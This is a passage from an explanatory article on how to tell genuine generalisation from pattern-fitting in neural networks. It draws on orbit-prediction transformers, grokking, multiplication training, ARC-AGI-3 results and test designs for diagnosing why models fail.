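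These networks have about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos usually trained only three of each kind, so the sizes of the effects may be very different in other networks. Some failures remained even when the totals were perfect, and he couldn't explain all of them. Still, the experiment is a good example of a system that fails because the right information, which it has, doesn't reach the decision in a usable form. The small models that gave the wrong letter count while containing the right one may be another example. In such cases, the remedy may be a better connection inside the network rather than more training examples.

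### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also solved many problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same advance from accurate prediction to general laws in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*.

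Researchers simulated planets moving around a sun, recorded their positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it hadn't been trained on. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. If the network had already learned Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough. But its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's. The formula also changed from one set of solar systems to another.

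The researchers' general method works for any problem with known states, such as the positions in a board game. A tester gives each state a random label, trains the network on a few labelled cases, and looks at how it labels the rest. A network that has learned the states should give the same label to inputs that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to inputs that lead to different states. Both checks are needed, because a network that gave every input the same label would pass the first.

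On the board game Othello, networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, rather than by where the pieces were. That is enough to predict a legal move, but not to work out who is winning. The 15-puzzle model seems to have a related fault, since it treats the same position differently depending on whether the game started there.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure partly to the form of its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a token. The bins covered 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each was about two million kilometres wide. The tokens for neighbouring bins started out unrelated, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, even with 20 billion tokens of training data. Without accurate distances,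 it had little chance of finding a force that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added random noise in training so that it would tolerate small errors in its earlier predictions. The network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had, but it still represented the force imprecisely. It represented the force more precisely when they gave it only the last two positions.

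Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse to, but they are enough for Newton's laws. If r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the previous, current and next positions, a short time Δt apart, then approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + a × Δt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes at r₁. The part 2r₁ − r₀ continues the planet's motion in a straight line. To predict how the orbit bends, the network has to work out a, which depends on the force. The table shows how accurately a simple probe could read each quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

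| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A transformer can therefore represent gravitational force accurately, so the original failure didn't come from a fixed limit of transformers. But much of the original argument still holds, because the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, and training for accurate prediction therefore didn't favour Newton's account. Liu and colleagues consider their restriction a very general assumption that the future depends only on the recent past. However, they chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need exactly two.

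Their test was also easier in two ways. The central body had the same strength of gravity in all their orbits, so the network only had to learn how the force varied with position around that body. They also looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network could use it in a new task. The Tsiokos experiment showed that a network can contain a quantity without using it well.

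### Networks that learn general rules

Other small networks have learned rules that apply well beyond their training examples. The best-known case is grokking, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small networks on part of a complete table of sums, such as those in the clock-like modular addition mentioned earlier. A network would first memorise the training examples and do badly on the rest of the table. Long after its score on the training examples had reached 100%, its score on the rest rose steeply, often to nearly 100%. Researchers who later examined the inner workings of such a network found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, a method that works for every pair of numbers.

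Grokking shows that a network which has only memorised its examples may still learn the rule with more training, so a failure partway through training is weak evidence of a limit. But the unseen sums came from the same table as the examples, so grokking provides little evidence about how networks handle larger numbers or other kinds of problem.

Multiplication is a harder case because each digit of the answer can depend on many digits of the question. In 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652, the thousands digit requires the sum

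4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 = 60

which uses every digit of both numbers. Adding the 6 carried from the hundreds gives 66, so the digit is 6 and another 6 carries over. A network has to store these partial results until it needs them.

Models trained in the standard way got fewer than 1% of four-digit multiplications right in a study by Xiaoyan Bai and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago and their colleagues, according to Kishor Alo, a Bengali-language magazine for young readers. Training had got stuck on a solution that didn't store the partial results. When the researchers also trained a model to keep track of what it was adding at each step, accuracy rose to 99%. Another training method, called implicit chain of thought, reached 100%. The model trained that way represented digits as combinations of waves, much like the angles in the grokking networks.

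These results count against the idea that transformers can't learn such rules. They fit Sutskever's view better, because the networks could represent the rule but didn't learn it through standard training. In the case that reached 99%, somebody had to know which intermediate step was missing, and for most everyday skills nobody could write down the missing step.

Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do* reports that Brenden Lake and colleagues taught a network the rules of a made-up language and tested it on new combinations of words. At its best, the network was right 100% of the time, compared with about 81% for 25 people. The researchers had designed the training to teach this kind of generalisation, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn it from ordinary text.

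Even when a network learns a rule, it may not learn it the way a person does. People add from the units upwards because each column needs the carry from the one before. According to *shattered compositionality* (2026), transformers trained on addition learned the thousands digit first, whichever order they had to write the digits in. A partly trained network could then get the total roughly right but the last digit wrong, whereas a child still learning to carry might get the last digit right and the total badly wrong.

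### From small networks to large models

A failure in a small network is only weak evidence about a large model. The puzzle model was trained only on solutions to scrambled boards. A commercial model was probably trained on text that includes the rules of the 15 puzzle, and with a suitable harness it could write a program to solve the puzzle. Size also matters, since *Why Larger Models Learn More* found that larger models could learn rare tasks that smaller ones missed. Similarly, o1-preview decoded rare ciphers much better than GPT-4 had.

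A test drawn from the same source as a model's training data will rarely include cases missing from that data, however large the model is. Such cases should be less common for a large model, because its training text is much broader than a million puzzle solutions, but they may also be harder to find, because nobody can list everything the text covers.

Small experiments are better at refuting a claimed limit than at establishing one. A single transformer that represents gravitational force refutes the claim that no transformer can, but even a hundred failures could all result from the wrong input format or too little training. Success on a simple task also doesn't show that models can generalise on harder ones, and a rule for adding numbers is far simpler than judging whether an experiment has ruled out a hypothesis.

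### From a failure to a limit

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, treats certain mistakes as strong evidence that current approaches won't lead to artificial general intelligence without new breakthroughs. Its author thinks developers might fix those particular mistakes after reading about them, and wouldn't change their mind if later models got all the same questions right.

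This may sound like a belief that no evidence could change, but it is partly reasonable. Suppose you think a deeper limit is as likely as not. You also think that a new question would defeat the model 80% of the time if there is a limit, and 40% of the time if there isn't. If the model fails, the probability of a limit rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

If the model succeeds, the probability that there is a limit has to fall, in this case to 25%. But once the developer has trained the model on that question, it will probably succeed whether or not there is a limit, so its success is no evidence either way. Results on new questions of the same type are still evidence, and anyone who counts failures on them as evidence for a limit has to count successes as evidence against one.

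A failure is stronger evidence of a deeper limit in how models generalise when it is much more likely in a model with that limit than in one without it. A model that reads text as tokens rather than letters might well miscount letters even if it otherwise generalised perfectly, so miscounting is very weak evidence of such a limit.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, is a reason to be careful about inferring a limit from a failure. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The models often identified what a single action did but couldn't combine such observations into a working understanding of the game. By its sixth action in one game, Opus 4.7 had found that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but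 it never worked out that it had to line up the container before using it.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. A deeper problem with generalisation would produce failures like this. But about four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, so the obstacle can't have been a permanent feature of language models. It is harder to say whether Astra now learns unfamiliar games as people do, because practice on similar games could also have raised its score.

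### How to tell the causes apart

A wrong answer may come from details lost in the input, missing training data, inconsistent use of a skill, or poor generalisation. A tester can often distinguish these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Details lost in the input | Give the same details in a clearer form, such as words or numbers | Most of the errors disappear |
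| Missing training data | Train on a few varied examples, then test on types left out of the training | Errors fall on the omitted types too |
| Inconsistent use of a skill | Ask the same question many times | The model is right sometimes, and more often than by guessing |
| Poor generalisation | Train on many varied examples, then test on types left out of the training | Errors fall only on the types in the training |

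A tester could tell a model in words that a clock's hour hand is at 75 degrees and its minute hand at 180. If the model answers 2:30, it can turn angles into a time, so its trouble with the picture probably lies in seeing the hands. If it still gets the time wrong, better vision alone won't help. The causes can also occur together. A model might fail to detect the angle of a thin hand and have learned to read only one style of dial.

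Correct answers need similar checks. Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at classifying skin lesions but partly relied on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often placed one beside malignant lesions. Testing it on photographs of the same lesion with and without a ruler would expose this. She also notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 but much worse on later ones, which suggests it had memorised many of the earlier problems.

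Mitchell recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. Quanta Magazine mentions her cautionary example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, but he was responding to slight movements by the people watching. He usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Testing Sutskever's claim would also require comparing models with people. A researcher could invent a game, teach it to both with the same examples, and measure how efficiently they learn by counting the examples each needs to reach 95% accuracy on similar cases. Once all had reached 95%, the researcher could change the game step by step and see how quickly accuracy fell. Without that shared starting point, a model might do badly on the variations only because it had learned the original game badly. If models lost accuracy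 much faster than people, and successive generations were no better, that would be strong evidence of a deeper problem with how they generalise. If the difference shrank as developers used larger models and broader data, the limit would look more like a feature of today's training.
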